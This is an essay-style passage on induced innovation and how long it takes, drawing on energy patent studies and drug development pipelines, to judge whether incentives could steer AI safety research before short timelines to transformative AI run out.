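# Time lags of induced innovation and short timelines to transformative AI

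## What induced innovation is, and the argument that it is too slow for AI

Induced innovation is invention steered in a particular direction by a change in prices, demand or policy. When a resource becomes more expensive, finding ways to use less of it becomes more profitable, so some inventors switch to that problem from other work. Economists have used the idea mainly to explain why machinery developed as it did and, since the oil shocks of the 1970s, to study energy technology. More recently, people worried about advanced AI have proposed steering AI research towards safety by similar means. This may be too slow, because inventors, and especially the users of inventions, have often taken years or decades to respond to a new incentive. Many forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, within a few years.

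The idea of induced innovation goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to explain why most of the inventions he could think of saved labour. Apart from wireless, he had trouble naming a clear case of one that saved capital. He argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the supply of labour for centuries, making labour relatively expensive, and that such a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention" that economises on whatever has become expensive. Hicks thought it was not enough to say that labour-saving inventions attract more notice because they cause more social friction, or that the physics and mechanics of the previous two centuries happened to suit heavy machinery.

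Suppose farm wages double while the price of machinery stays the same. A machine that replaces ten harvest workers now saves its owner twice as much money each season, so more people try to build one. Hicks called inventions of this kind "induced". He called inventions "autonomous" if they don't result from a change in relative prices, for instance because they come from a scientific discovery. He also noticed that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable before, but nobody looked for them until prices changed. The difference matters for deliberate efforts to induce innovation, because an invention induced by a subsidy goes out of use when the subsidy ends unless it would have been profitable anyway.

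Hicks was optimistic about the speed of induced innovation. He wrote that inventive activity "usually makes itself felt quickly enough" that industry seldom keeps using methods unsuited to new conditions for long. He offered no measurements, and economists had few until patent data became easy to use.

Policy can induce innovation, as prices can, and the form of the policy can affect the direction of innovation as well as the amount. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) describes a case from American coal-fired power stations. Before 1990, federal rules required most new coal plants to fit scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Inventors worked on making scrubbers cheaper to run. Nobody gained by exceeding 90%, and the removal rate did not improve. The Clean Air Act of 1990 required larger cuts in emissions, introduced tradable permits and let firms choose how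 to comply. The number of scrubber patents then fell, but the new knowledge raised removal efficiency by 1.71% a year. In 1995, the first year of permit trading, plants installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95% of the sulphur dioxide.

### Steering AI with the same tools

Steering here means deliberately changing which technologies people develop first, in favour of safer AI and defences against its misuse. It uses the ordinary tools of innovation policy, such as grants, which pay researchers in advance. ARIA, a research funding agency of the British government, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. According to ARIA's call for proposals (2025), the programme aims to develop quantitative safety guarantees using mathematical proofs, and to show how one might build "gatekeeper" systems that find and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The usual economic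 case for public grants seems to apply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay for it upfront while much of the benefit goes to competitors who can read and copy the results.

A prize pays only on success. A purchase commitment promises a market for a product. For example, a government might promise to buy a fixed number of devices that restrict a data centre to running finished AI models, before any firm has made such a device.

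Rules and penalties influence firms through their costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the seller some reason to invest in safety even without a regulator. Audits and fines increase that investment without public spending, but they reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but they require funding. The model assumes that all the customer firms are alike, and it addresses how much the seller invests, not how soon the investment produces results.

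The same tools can serve other purposes. According to the summary in *From Firms to Computation* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu would equalise the taxes on labour and capital and direct research subsidies to AI that complements workers. The tax change applies Hicks's idea quite directly, since it alters the relative price of labour.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general strategy "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

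It is often unclear which technologies those are. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today.

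Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, restates the principle in terms of relative timing. A safeguard may modify the risky technology, protect people from it, or replace it, but it has to arrive early enough to matter. One that takes ten years to develop is early enough if the danger is twelve years away, but not if it is three years away. For AI, Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful systems arrive before there is a method of ensuring their safety. He thinks efforts to speed up a safeguard work better if it acts directly on the problem and if researchers can improve an existing technical core, because entirely new tools may take too long or never arrive, even with grant funding.

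### Why a lag has several parts

A time lag is the time between a change in incentives and a specified effect. It matters which effect is meant, because an inventor may file a patent many years before the product is in wide use. The full lag has four stages. The decision lag runs from when a problem is recognized to when a law, grant or price is in force. The research lag runs from the incentive to new results or patents, the development lag from a result to a tested and usable product, and the adoption lag from a usable product to wide use.

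Popp uses a similar sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, which he takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Diffusion typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then level as the market fills. The sequence has no decision stage. Energy prices don't need one because they can rise without a vote, but a subsidy for AI safety research has to be approved by a legislature, or at least a funding committee. Applying lags measured from energy prices to AI policy therefore requires adding the time that approval takes.

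Adding up all four stages, on the other hand, can overstate the total, because they can overlap. A hypothetical grant scheme might take 18 months to decide, 24 for research, 12 for development and 24 for adoption, which adds up to 78 months, or six and a half years. But if researchers hear of the scheme and begin in month 6, engineers might start testing early results in month 24, before the research ends in month 30. Testing then finishes in month 36 and adoption in month 60, so the total is five years. Holding the final vote in month 12 instead of month 18 would now change nothing, unless it also got the researchers started sooner. The total depends on the slowest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, so shortening a step outside that chain doesn't change the end date.

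A total also leaves out how the effect is spread over time. With a fixed delay, the whole effect arrives at the end of the waiting period. A distributed lag spreads it over many years, with part of it early. Suppose that a new incentive will eventually double the amount of safety research. If the doubling arrives all at once after five years, someone with a three-year deadline gets none of it. If instead each year brings a fifth of the increase still outstanding, the average delay is again five years, but 20% of the increase has arrived after one year, 49% after three, 67% after five and about 90% after ten. Popp's estimates for energy patents show a distributed lag, with over half of the full response to a price rise occurring within five years.

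Inventors can respond to an incentive before it takes effect. They care about the prices they expect when their product reaches the market, so a credible announcement of a future tax or purchase can prompt them to start work at once. They can also respond to a danger they foresee. Sandberg gives the example of encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current systems, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others began developing resistant ones before such a machine existed.

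Expectations can also slow the response. In Popp's model, inventors predict future energy prices from a weighted average of past ones, so a price that has been high for one year influences them less than one that has been high for five. Inventors would presumably also respond less to a safety subsidy if they thought the next government might cancel it.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms it is possible to state the case against steering fairly exactly. It rests on a timeline, which is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, ideally in the form of a probability distribution over dates. The argument runs:

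1. Induced innovation takes years to decades.
2. Transformative AI will probably arrive in the late 2020s.
3. Steering AI research is subject to lags of similar length.
4. Steering that has not taken full effect by then is worth little.

Therefore steering by incentives is irrelevant.

Premise 1 is a generalisation from history, and how true it is depends on which effect is measured, since a first patent can come long before wide use. The next three sections cover the lags for patents, medicines and energy technologies.

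Premise 2 is a forecast, and the section on the arrival of transformative AI compares it with current forecasts. The conclusion omits the premise's "probably". If the late 2020s are only the most likely date, the argument doesn't settle how much steering is worth if AI takes longer.

Premise 3 applies the historical lags to AI by analogy. The analogy could fail because AI experiments need neither factories nor clinical trials. It could also hold, because legislatures may pass laws about AI no faster than other laws. Three sections examine how long governments and funders take to act, how quickly AI researchers respond to a new incentive, and whether AI assistance shortens the lags.

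Premise 4 is about value, and the section on partial or late effects discusses it. The premise needs its own defence if the lag is distributed, because part of the effect can then arrive before the rest, which can't happen under a fixed delay. That defence must explain why half of the intended research, or all of it a year late, would have almost no value.

### Who holds something like it

The four premises rarely appear together in print. Perhaps the closest paper is *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. Its title page credits OpenAI's o1 model and Deep Research tool with preparing the text, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, with reviewing and editing it. It starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems rapidly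 improve themselves while companies and states race each other. The paper considers whether "responsible innovation", an approach from the 2010s, could work in such a world. Researchers who follow this approach are meant to think ahead about consequences, consult the people affected, question their own aims and change course when necessary.

The paper argues that the approach would not be enough by itself. Consultation needs time and openness, but in the scenario capabilities jump every month and laboratories guard their results. Policy takes years to change, far longer than the weeks or months in which AI develops. The signs the paper lists that this is already happening include companies that cut their ethics teams and a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large training runs but had little effect. The paper also mentions a 2023 US executive order, revoked by a new administration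 in early 2025, that required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results.

All this supports a version of premise 3, but for ethics boards and voluntary principles, which work by persuasion, rather than for taxes or prizes, which work through self-interest. The paper has no evidence on how fast researchers follow money, and its more radical remedies include windfall taxes and other economic disincentives to racing. It concludes that the window for steering is "narrower, but not yet closed", although it may be too late once the world looks like the scenario. Some of the paper's figures come from LinkedIn posts, so it serves better as a statement of the view than as evidence for it.

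Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a claim close to premise 4. The research note compares what people can achieve if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, strategies that pay off slowly, such as outreach to high-school and college students, lose value, and donors concerned with AI safety would probably be unable to spend most of their money well in time. Forethought does not conclude, however, that people should drop all slow strategies. Many strategies are useful across a range of dates, and work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* bears on premise 2. It argues that well-informed people disagree so much about dates that any narrow forecast is unreasonable.

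Adoption may be the stage most at risk from fast progress. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will in most cases arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading. Safeguards that need wide use would then have less time than those that a few laboratories can apply themselves. Fast progress also shortens the time for research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, each generation of systems is replaced twice as soon, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. The paper proposes restraint in developing capabilities, which would lengthen the time available without changing the lag.

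Some opponents of steering would reject it even if every lag were short. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, objects that policymakers cannot know which technologies will turn out well. EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that the laser's inventor described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". EIG also fears that the largest AI firms would end up writing the rules. It mainly opposes attempts to steer AI towards creating jobs, and it accepts that governments already shape innovation through grants, so the objection is weaker against a grant for safety research. The company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, goes further and argues that nobody controls the path of technology.

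In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago replies to Mechanize that people invent technology rather than discover it, and that they have steered it before. He offers renewable energy as a model. How encouraging that model is depends on how long renewable energy took, so the dispute returns to premise 1. Sandberg also favours steering, partly on the political grounds that researchers resist threats to their funding and welcome new money. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues for shaping AI's development.

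Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technology. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario lets the leading AI race ahead while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He expects a later date than 2027, and grants that his arguments are stronger the longer the timeline. In an earlier post, reported by Bitcoinist, he wrote that superintelligence could be as little as five years away, and that speeding up good technology would not be enough without liability rules and regulation.

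## How quickly patents respond to prices and policy

Patents are the most convenient record of how soon inventors react to a new incentive. Each patent lists its application date and a code for its technology, so economists can count inventions in a narrow field by year. The best-studied case is the energy crisis of the 1970s. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, and American energy prices peaked in 1981. By application date, Popp counts 10 American solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The embargo probably came too late in 1973 to explain all of that year's increase, but the count rose sixfold over the next two years.

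Solar energy was an extreme case. The table below gives patent counts for four of the 22 technologies in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), a draft of Popp's main article on the subject. The counts cover patents that the US patent office eventually granted to American inventors, excluding those held by government agencies.

| Year of application | Solar energy | Wind power | Heat exchange (general) | Fuel cells |
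|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10 | 7 | 340 | 33 |
| 1973 | 36 | 4 | 346 | 28 |
| 1974 | 104 | 20 | 382 | 26 |
| 1975 | 218 | 37 | 418 | 38 |
| 1977 | 367 | 29 | 505 | 52 |
| 1979 | 295 | 33 | 462 | 40 |
| 1981 | 208 | 37 | 382 | 54 |
| 1985 | 85 | 9 | 286 | 54 |
| 1990 | 26 | 6 | 337 | 60 |

Heat exchange was already a large field in 1972, and its patents rose by about half in five years. Fuel cell patents hardly reacted to the embargo at first. Popp thinks they rose later because power companies had overestimated demand and built too many large plants in the 1970s, which made small units that they could add as needed more attractive in the 1980s.

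### How much of the response arrives each year

Popp (2002), the published version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how much and how quickly patenting responds to energy prices. It covered 11 technologies, including solar energy, fuel cells, heat pumps and waste heat recovery. It measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. The long-run elasticity is 0.354, so a permanent 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.4%, and a doubling increases it by about 28%.

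The timing depends on a second number, an adjustment coefficient of 0.829. In the average of past prices from which Popp's inventors predict future ones, each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's. If the weights add up to one, the current price gets a weight of 1 − 0.829, or 17%. Last year's price gets 14% and the price of the year before gets 12%. When the price rises and stays high, expensive years gradually replace cheap ones in the average. After *n* years their combined weight is

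1 − 0.829ⁿ

which is also the share of the final effect that has arrived. Economists call this a geometric distributed lag, because the part still to come shrinks by the same proportion every year.

| Years since the price rise | Share of the final effect | Increase in energy patenting after a 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 61% | 2.1% |
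| 10 | 85% | 2.9% |
| Eventually | 100% | 3.4% |

Half of the effect has arrived when 0.829ⁿ equals 0.5, which gives a median lag of 3.70 years. The mean lag is 0.829 divided by 0.171, or 4.85 years. Popp swapped these figures in his 2003 paper, giving a mean of 3.71 and a median of 4.86. That can't be right for a geometric lag, because its long tail of late responses pulls the mean above the median. The mean of 4.85 years assumes that the first year's response arrives without delay. If that response counts as a year late, as in the earlier example of doubling safety research, the mean is 5.85 years.

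Popp concluded that innovation responds quickly to incentives. With the median corrected, half of the effect arrives in less than four years. That is quick for the climate modelers he was writing for, who consider periods of a century or more, but someone who needs results in three years would get only 43% of the effect. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with a version of premise 1 in which little happens for a decade.

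### Doubt and research time

Taken literally, Popp's model includes no research time. Inventors act immediately on the price they expect, and the whole lag comes from how long they take to believe that a price rise will last. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) also interprets the coefficient as the speed at which people adjust their expectations. But Popp could observe only prices and patents. If inventors believed in the new price immediately but took years to hire engineers and run experiments, their patents could follow much the same curve. The coefficient alone therefore can't show how much of the lag comes from slowly changing expectations and how much comes from the time needed to develop inventions.

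It would be useful to know how much of the lag comes from inventors' doubt, because governments can reduce that doubt, for example with a fifteen-year contract to buy a product at a fixed price. A credible promise might make the response noticeably faster than Popp's curve, but it can't be expected to bring the whole response forward to the first year, since even a convinced inventor has to do the research.

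Inventors' doubt about future prices may not explain the whole lag. Aghion and colleagues note that fuel prices behave roughly like a random walk, in which the best forecast of next year's price is this year's price. Inventors who knew this would ignore older prices. So either inventors in the 1970s and 1980s were more cautious than they needed to be, or some of the apparent caution in Popp's model was time spent on research.

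Inventors produced many of the first solar patents within two years, which seems to suggest the opposite, but some of these inventions may not have needed much new research. In his draft, Popp separated technologies that supply energy, such as solar and wind power, from those that save it. For the supply technologies, the elasticity was 1.08 for the current year's price and −0.89 for the previous year's, so a price rise produced a burst of patents in the first year and most of the effect disappeared in the second. Popp suggests that inventors had worked out many of these ideas before the crisis and took them "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Improving an established technology such as a heat exchanger usually required a new research project.

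For the same reason, a field with little unused science to draw on would presumably respond more slowly to any incentive. According to *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, the average time between the publication of a scientific finding and its use in a clean energy patent has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. An inventor who files a patent two years after a price rise may therefore be using science published well before the rise.

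Patenting may also have increased in anticipation of a policy, before it took effect. *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies* (Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone, 2012) counts patents worldwide for technologies that reduce emissions from power generation. The total was fairly stable from 1978 until 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and then rose rapidly. The treaty did not come into force until 2005. Lanzi and colleagues suggest that political attention to climate change may have contributed to the rise. The only evidence for this is the timing, though, and oil prices also began to climb at the end of the 1990s.

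### Evidence from cars, factories and carbon permits

Popp's figures are totals for whole technologies in one country, so an economic shock that affected both energy prices and patenting could distort them. Aghion and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following 3,412 individual firms and inventors that patented car technology. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions with patents in Europe, Japan and the United States, which screened out many worthless ones.

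Car makers sell in different countries, which tax fuel differently, so each firm faced its own fuel price. Aghion and colleagues calculated each firm's price from the countries where it had sought patents before 1986, then compared that price with the firm's patenting from 1986 to 2005. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

The response was much larger than in Popp's data, for which Aghion and colleagues give a short-run elasticity of 0.06 (17% of 0.354). Crabb and Johnson's study is a closer comparison. It applied Popp's method to American car patents and found an elasticity of about 0.4. Both earlier studies counted improvements in fuel efficiency as clean. When Aghion and colleagues did the same, their figure fell to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even so, the response varies a good deal between industries, so a single elasticity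 for "innovation" would be misleading.

Aghion and colleagues' results are less informative about the lag. They estimated an elasticity of clean patents to fuel prices of 0.88 using the same year's price, and 0.97, 1.10 and 1.08 using prices from one, two and three years earlier. Each estimate has a standard error of between 0.35 and 0.40, so the differences mean little. Because fuel that is expensive one year is usually expensive the next, they couldn't separate the effects when they put several years' prices into the same regression. They report that Popp had the same difficulty. The smooth curve in Popp's estimates is therefore partly an assumption, since the data fit a geometric lag but don't show its shape year by year.

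*The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (Ley, Stucki and Woerter, 2016) reports the broadest test, covering ten manufacturing industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. These countries produce more than 95% of the world's green patents. A 10% rise in the average energy price of the previous five years increased the number of green patents by 3.4% and the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8%. The first figure is almost the same as Popp's long-run estimate, though this may be partly luck because the data are so different. The effect was larger at longer lags between prices and patents, as one would expect if the response builds up over several years.

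*Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for inventions that save critical minerals. The response strengthens over time and is especially large for battery minerals and rare earth elements.

Lanzi and colleagues found that higher fossil fuel prices increased patenting in renewable energy but had no effect on patenting in nuclear power, using data from 11 OECD countries between 1978 and 2008. Patents for more efficient fossil fuel plants rose with fuel prices at first, then fell as prices climbed further. This is probably because burning coal more efficiently is worthwhile when coal is moderately expensive, but switching to something else makes more sense once it becomes very expensive. An incentive can therefore speed up improvements to the old technology before it shifts inventors to the replacement.

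All these studies use energy prices as a stand-in for policy. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, allows a more direct test because it covered some industrial plants but not smaller ones. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares firms inside the market with similar firms outside it. The market increased low-carbon patenting among the covered firms by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. Since most low-carbon patents came from firms outside the market, the increase for Europe as a whole was nearly 1%. Permit prices collapsed in 2007, so firms had little reason to count on a high carbon price, and a steadier price might have increased patenting more.

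The evidence that grants induce patents is weaker than the evidence that prices do. In his draft, Popp estimated that the US government had to spend over $100 million more on energy research to induce one additional private patent, while the average patent took about $1 million of research spending. He warns that the figure is hard to interpret. Before 1981 the government paid for large projects meant to produce marketable technologies, such as synthetic fuel from coal, which may have replaced private work. Afterwards it concentrated on early-stage research, which takes longer to lead to a patent and may never do so.

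Aghion and colleagues found no effect of public research spending on patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. They did find an effect on patents for more efficient engines, but most of the money went to energy efficiency. This suggests that grants can influence the direction of research, but mainly towards what they fund. Proposals for steering AI rely heavily on grants, so the lag Popp found for energy prices is at best an indirect guide to how fast those proposals would work.

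### Who responds first

Patent totals don't show whether a higher price makes existing specialists work harder or attracts new people. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) investigated this in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* by following nearly 950,000 inventors. They found that energy inventors rarely cross between fields. On average between 1990 and 2019, 30% had recently patented only in clean electricity, 60% only in fossil fuels or more efficient combustion, and 10% in both.

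Dugoua and Gerarden then found that a 10% rise in the price of natural gas, which competes with clean electricity, led the average inventor already working on clean electricity to produce about 5% more clean patents. The number of newcomers rose by up to 6%, depending on their background and how much time had passed since the price rise. To compare the two effects, they calculated what would happen if gas prices rose by the equivalent of a $51 charge per ton of carbon dioxide. Clean patenting would increase by about a third in the medium run. Most of the increase would come from inventors already in the field, with a smaller part from people who had never patented anything and little from fossil fuel inventors.

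The gas price mainly affects how much existing specialists produce. Newcomers account for more than half of all clean patents over the whole period, but they contribute little to this response because people enter a growing field for many reasons besides this year's gas price, such as what they studied at university and who offered them a job. The same percentage response yields far fewer inventions in a field with 50 specialists than in one with 5,000, because far fewer people can respond at once. Training or recruiting more specialists would make later incentives more effective, although training takes time.

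### Why energy patenting peaked before prices did

Solar patents peaked at 367 in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, the year energy prices peaked. On Popp's curve, they should have kept rising for as long as prices did. Patents in most of the other energy technologies also peaked in the late 1970s.

Popp attributes the fall in patenting to diminishing returns within a field: inventors make the easier improvements first, and each later one is harder to find. To test this, he looked at how often new patents cite older ones, assuming that inventors cite work they have built on. After correcting for the number of later patents that could have cited each patent, and for changes in the patent office's habits, he found that in most of the technologies, newer energy patents were less likely to be cited than older ones. Inventors in the early 1980s thus had less useful recent work to build on. Loss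 of political support could also explain the fall, but Popp points out that patenting began to decline under President Carter, when government support for energy research was at its highest.

In the draft, a typical year's change in the usefulness of earlier work altered patenting by 6.8%, twice the 3.4% from a typical year's change in energy prices. Usefulness sometimes rose over time. In fuel cells and the continuous casting of metal, it did not peak until around 1980, after new discoveries had reopened fields that had seen heavy patenting in the 1960s.

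Popp's estimate of the price effect depends on this correction. When he replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy patenting, which makes no economic sense. Popp takes this as evidence that the citation measure is needed, because returns fall most when research is most intense, and a steady trend can't capture that. This defence is reasonable, but one still can't read the elasticity of 0.354 directly off the patent counts.

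The lag formula describes how inventors would respond if the supply of good ideas stayed the same. Under diminishing returns, that supply shrinks, and patenting rises quickly, peaks and declines even while the incentive remains. A long-lasting incentive may therefore deliver more of its useful results in the early years than the formula implies. This helps anyone with a short deadline, provided the field has ideas that people can develop quickly.

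### What a patent date leaves out

Patent dates make inventors seem to respond faster than they do. Legal protection runs from the application date and applying is cheap, so inventors have good reason to file early, often long before they have a product. During the period Popp studied, the US patent office also kept applications secret until it granted them, on average about two years later. Other inventors could not learn from a solar patent filed in 1975 until about 1977, unless they heard about it some other way.

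Patent counts miss many inventions, because some firms would rather keep them secret than publish the details. Most patents have little commercial value, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built or bought the invention. Still, new inventions do affect energy use. Popp matched patents to the 13 energy-intensive American industries that used them, and estimated that induced innovation accounts for about a third of the change in energy consumption after a price change. The other two thirds come from firms using less energy with existing technology, for example by replacing fuel with labour or materials.

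The annual flow of new patents can respond within a year or two, but it takes more than a decade to outweigh the knowledge accumulated in an older technology. Aghion and colleagues found that firms tend to continue in the direction they have already taken. A car maker is likely to produce more engine patents if it already has many, or if its engineers work in a country where other firms produce them. They used these estimates to simulate how the world's stock of clean and dirty car patents would change after 2005, with older patents counting for less each year. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the clean stock would catch up with the dirty one only well after 2030. With a permanent price rise of 10%, it would still not catch up by 2030. With a rise of 40%, it would catch up in 2020, after 15 years.

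The use of a technology changes even more slowly than patenting. In 2010, about 33 years after solar patents peaked in the United States, solar and wind power together produced 1.8% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures that Lanzi and colleagues cite.

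## How long drug pipelines take, in normal times and in emergencies

Patents show when an inventor had an idea, but not when anyone could use it. Medicine has better records. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must test the drug in a series of clinical trials and then get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trials and approvals have dates, so economists can see which stages of the pipeline a new incentive has affected so far.

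### Where the years go

Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to go from first research to approval (Acemoglu and Linn, *Market Size in Innovation*, 2004). Vaccines take seven to eight years on average from the start of clinical trials to approval, and other drugs take about as long (Finkelstein, *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, 2004). That leaves two to eight years for laboratory and animal studies. Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, the two longest stages of testing, typically take about 40 months each, according to the medical publisher Becaris Publishing.

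| Stage | What happens | Typical duration | What it mainly waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal research | Scientists look for a promising molecule and test it on cells and animals | 2 to 8 years | Knowledge and money |
| Permission for human trials | The FDA can object to the company's plan | 30 days, after months of preparation | Paperwork |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen volunteers take the drug, to find a safe dose | 1 to 2 years | Recruitment and safety checks |
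| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | About 40 months | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison treatment | About 40 months | Recruitment and follow-up |
| FDA review | Officials examine the results | 6 to 12 months | Paperwork |

The figures come from different decades, so their sum is only approximate. They also cover only drugs that succeeded. *Is the price right?* puts the chance that a potential drug passes all its trials and wins approval at less than 10% on average, and at about 3.5% for cancer drugs.

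Some of the waiting depends on biology. To test whether a drug extends life, researchers have to follow patients until enough have died to reveal a difference between those who took it and those who didn't. A side effect that appears after two years takes two years to find, whatever the budget. Enrolling more patients helps up to a point, because a large group will have a hundred heart attacks sooner than a small one. But neither larger trials nor better ways of finding molecules, such as using AI to design proteins, make a patient's illness progress faster.

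Other delays depend on money or paperwork. Companies have to write a trial plan, sign contracts with hospitals and satisfy ethics boards. Because most candidates fail, companies also avoid wasting money by usually not paying for a Phase 3 trial until they have seen the Phase 2 results, and not building a factory until approval looks likely. As a result, the drugs that succeed take longer to reach patients.

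Long trials also discourage companies from starting a project. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this effect in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials of early treatment or prevention, because patients with advanced disease die sooner, so a difference in survival shows up sooner. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and the patent runs for 20 years from the application. A drug that needs five years of testing has 15 years of protected sales left, while one that needs 15 has five. Budish and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that companies favor projects with shorter trials, partly because the patent term is fixed and partly because companies may be too impatient. They think many years of life are lost as a result.

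Budish and colleagues consider three remedies: subsidies for the neglected research, a different patent design, and surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign used in place of the outcome that matters, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. It shortens the wait for results, but the early sign may mislead. A prize or subsidy that rewarded any useful result in AI safety would presumably face the same bias, because most entrants would choose projects they could finish quickly.

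### Demand that companies can see coming

A company with a 15-year pipeline can still have a drug ready on time if it knows 15 years ahead that people will want it. Acemoglu and Linn provide the best-known evidence that companies plan ahead this way. A good new drug enlarges its own market, so a correlation between large markets and many drugs is weak evidence that larger markets lead companies to develop more drugs. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used a cause of market growth that drug companies don't control, the ageing of the American baby boomers.

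Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the 1990s to find how much people of each age spent on each category. They held these spending patterns fixed and calculated how the potential market for each category changed between 1970 and 2000 as the size and incomes of each age group changed. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the markets for drugs that young people use shrank relative to those for drugs that middle-aged people use. They then compared these changes in market size with the FDA's drug approvals.

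A 1% larger potential market went with about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics, which copy existing drugs. This large response is plausible because potential market size counts only people and their incomes. In a separate survey, actual use rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual use. Acemoglu and Linn also check the figure against costs. A 2.5% larger market would bring in about $1.5 billion over 15 years for an average category. Developing a drug cost around $800 million, so one additional drug is a believable response.

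The estimate describes how companies divide their work between categories. When Acemoglu and Linn removed the controls for each period, so that growth of the market as a whole also counted, the response fell from about 4% to 0.2%. Many other things changed over those 30 years, so the second figure is hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that demand can redirect drug development much more easily than it can increase the total, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer development. The main result survived most of their checks, but it depends heavily on antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 1.7%, with a standard error of 2.0.

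Acemoglu and Linn found no sign that drug approvals followed the past size of the market, as they would have if companies had waited for a market to grow and then spent 10 to 15 years developing drugs for it. Approvals of non-generic drugs as a whole followed the size of the market in the same five-year period. Approvals of drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States followed the size of the market five years later somewhat more closely than its current size, with an estimate of 5.8% against 3.5%. Adding the 10 to 15 years of development, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to expected demand 10 to 20 years ahead.

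This is an inference, because they observed approvals and not the dates when research began. Market size also changes slowly, so the estimates can't sharply separate one period from the next. And non-generic drugs include new versions of old medicines, which may have taken much less than ten years to develop and so would have a shorter lead.

Even so, the study shows that companies can offset part of a long lag by starting early. Developing the drugs took as long as ever, but patients didn't have to wait through all of it, because companies could use census data to predict how many 55-year-olds there would be in 15 years. There is a limit to how early a company will start, because in Acemoglu and Linn's model, one that finishes too soon risks losing its lead to a better drug before the market has grown. Demand for AI safeguards is far harder to predict than demand for heart drugs, since much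 of it depends on laws that don't exist yet. A government could make it more predictable by committing credibly to a purchase or a rule well in advance.

### Trials respond within a year or two, approvals much later

Governments rarely announce policies 15 years in advance. Finkelstein studied three American policies that took vaccine makers by surprise. In 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people harmed by certain childhood vaccines, which protected the manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. The policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, but each also made developing better ones more profitable.

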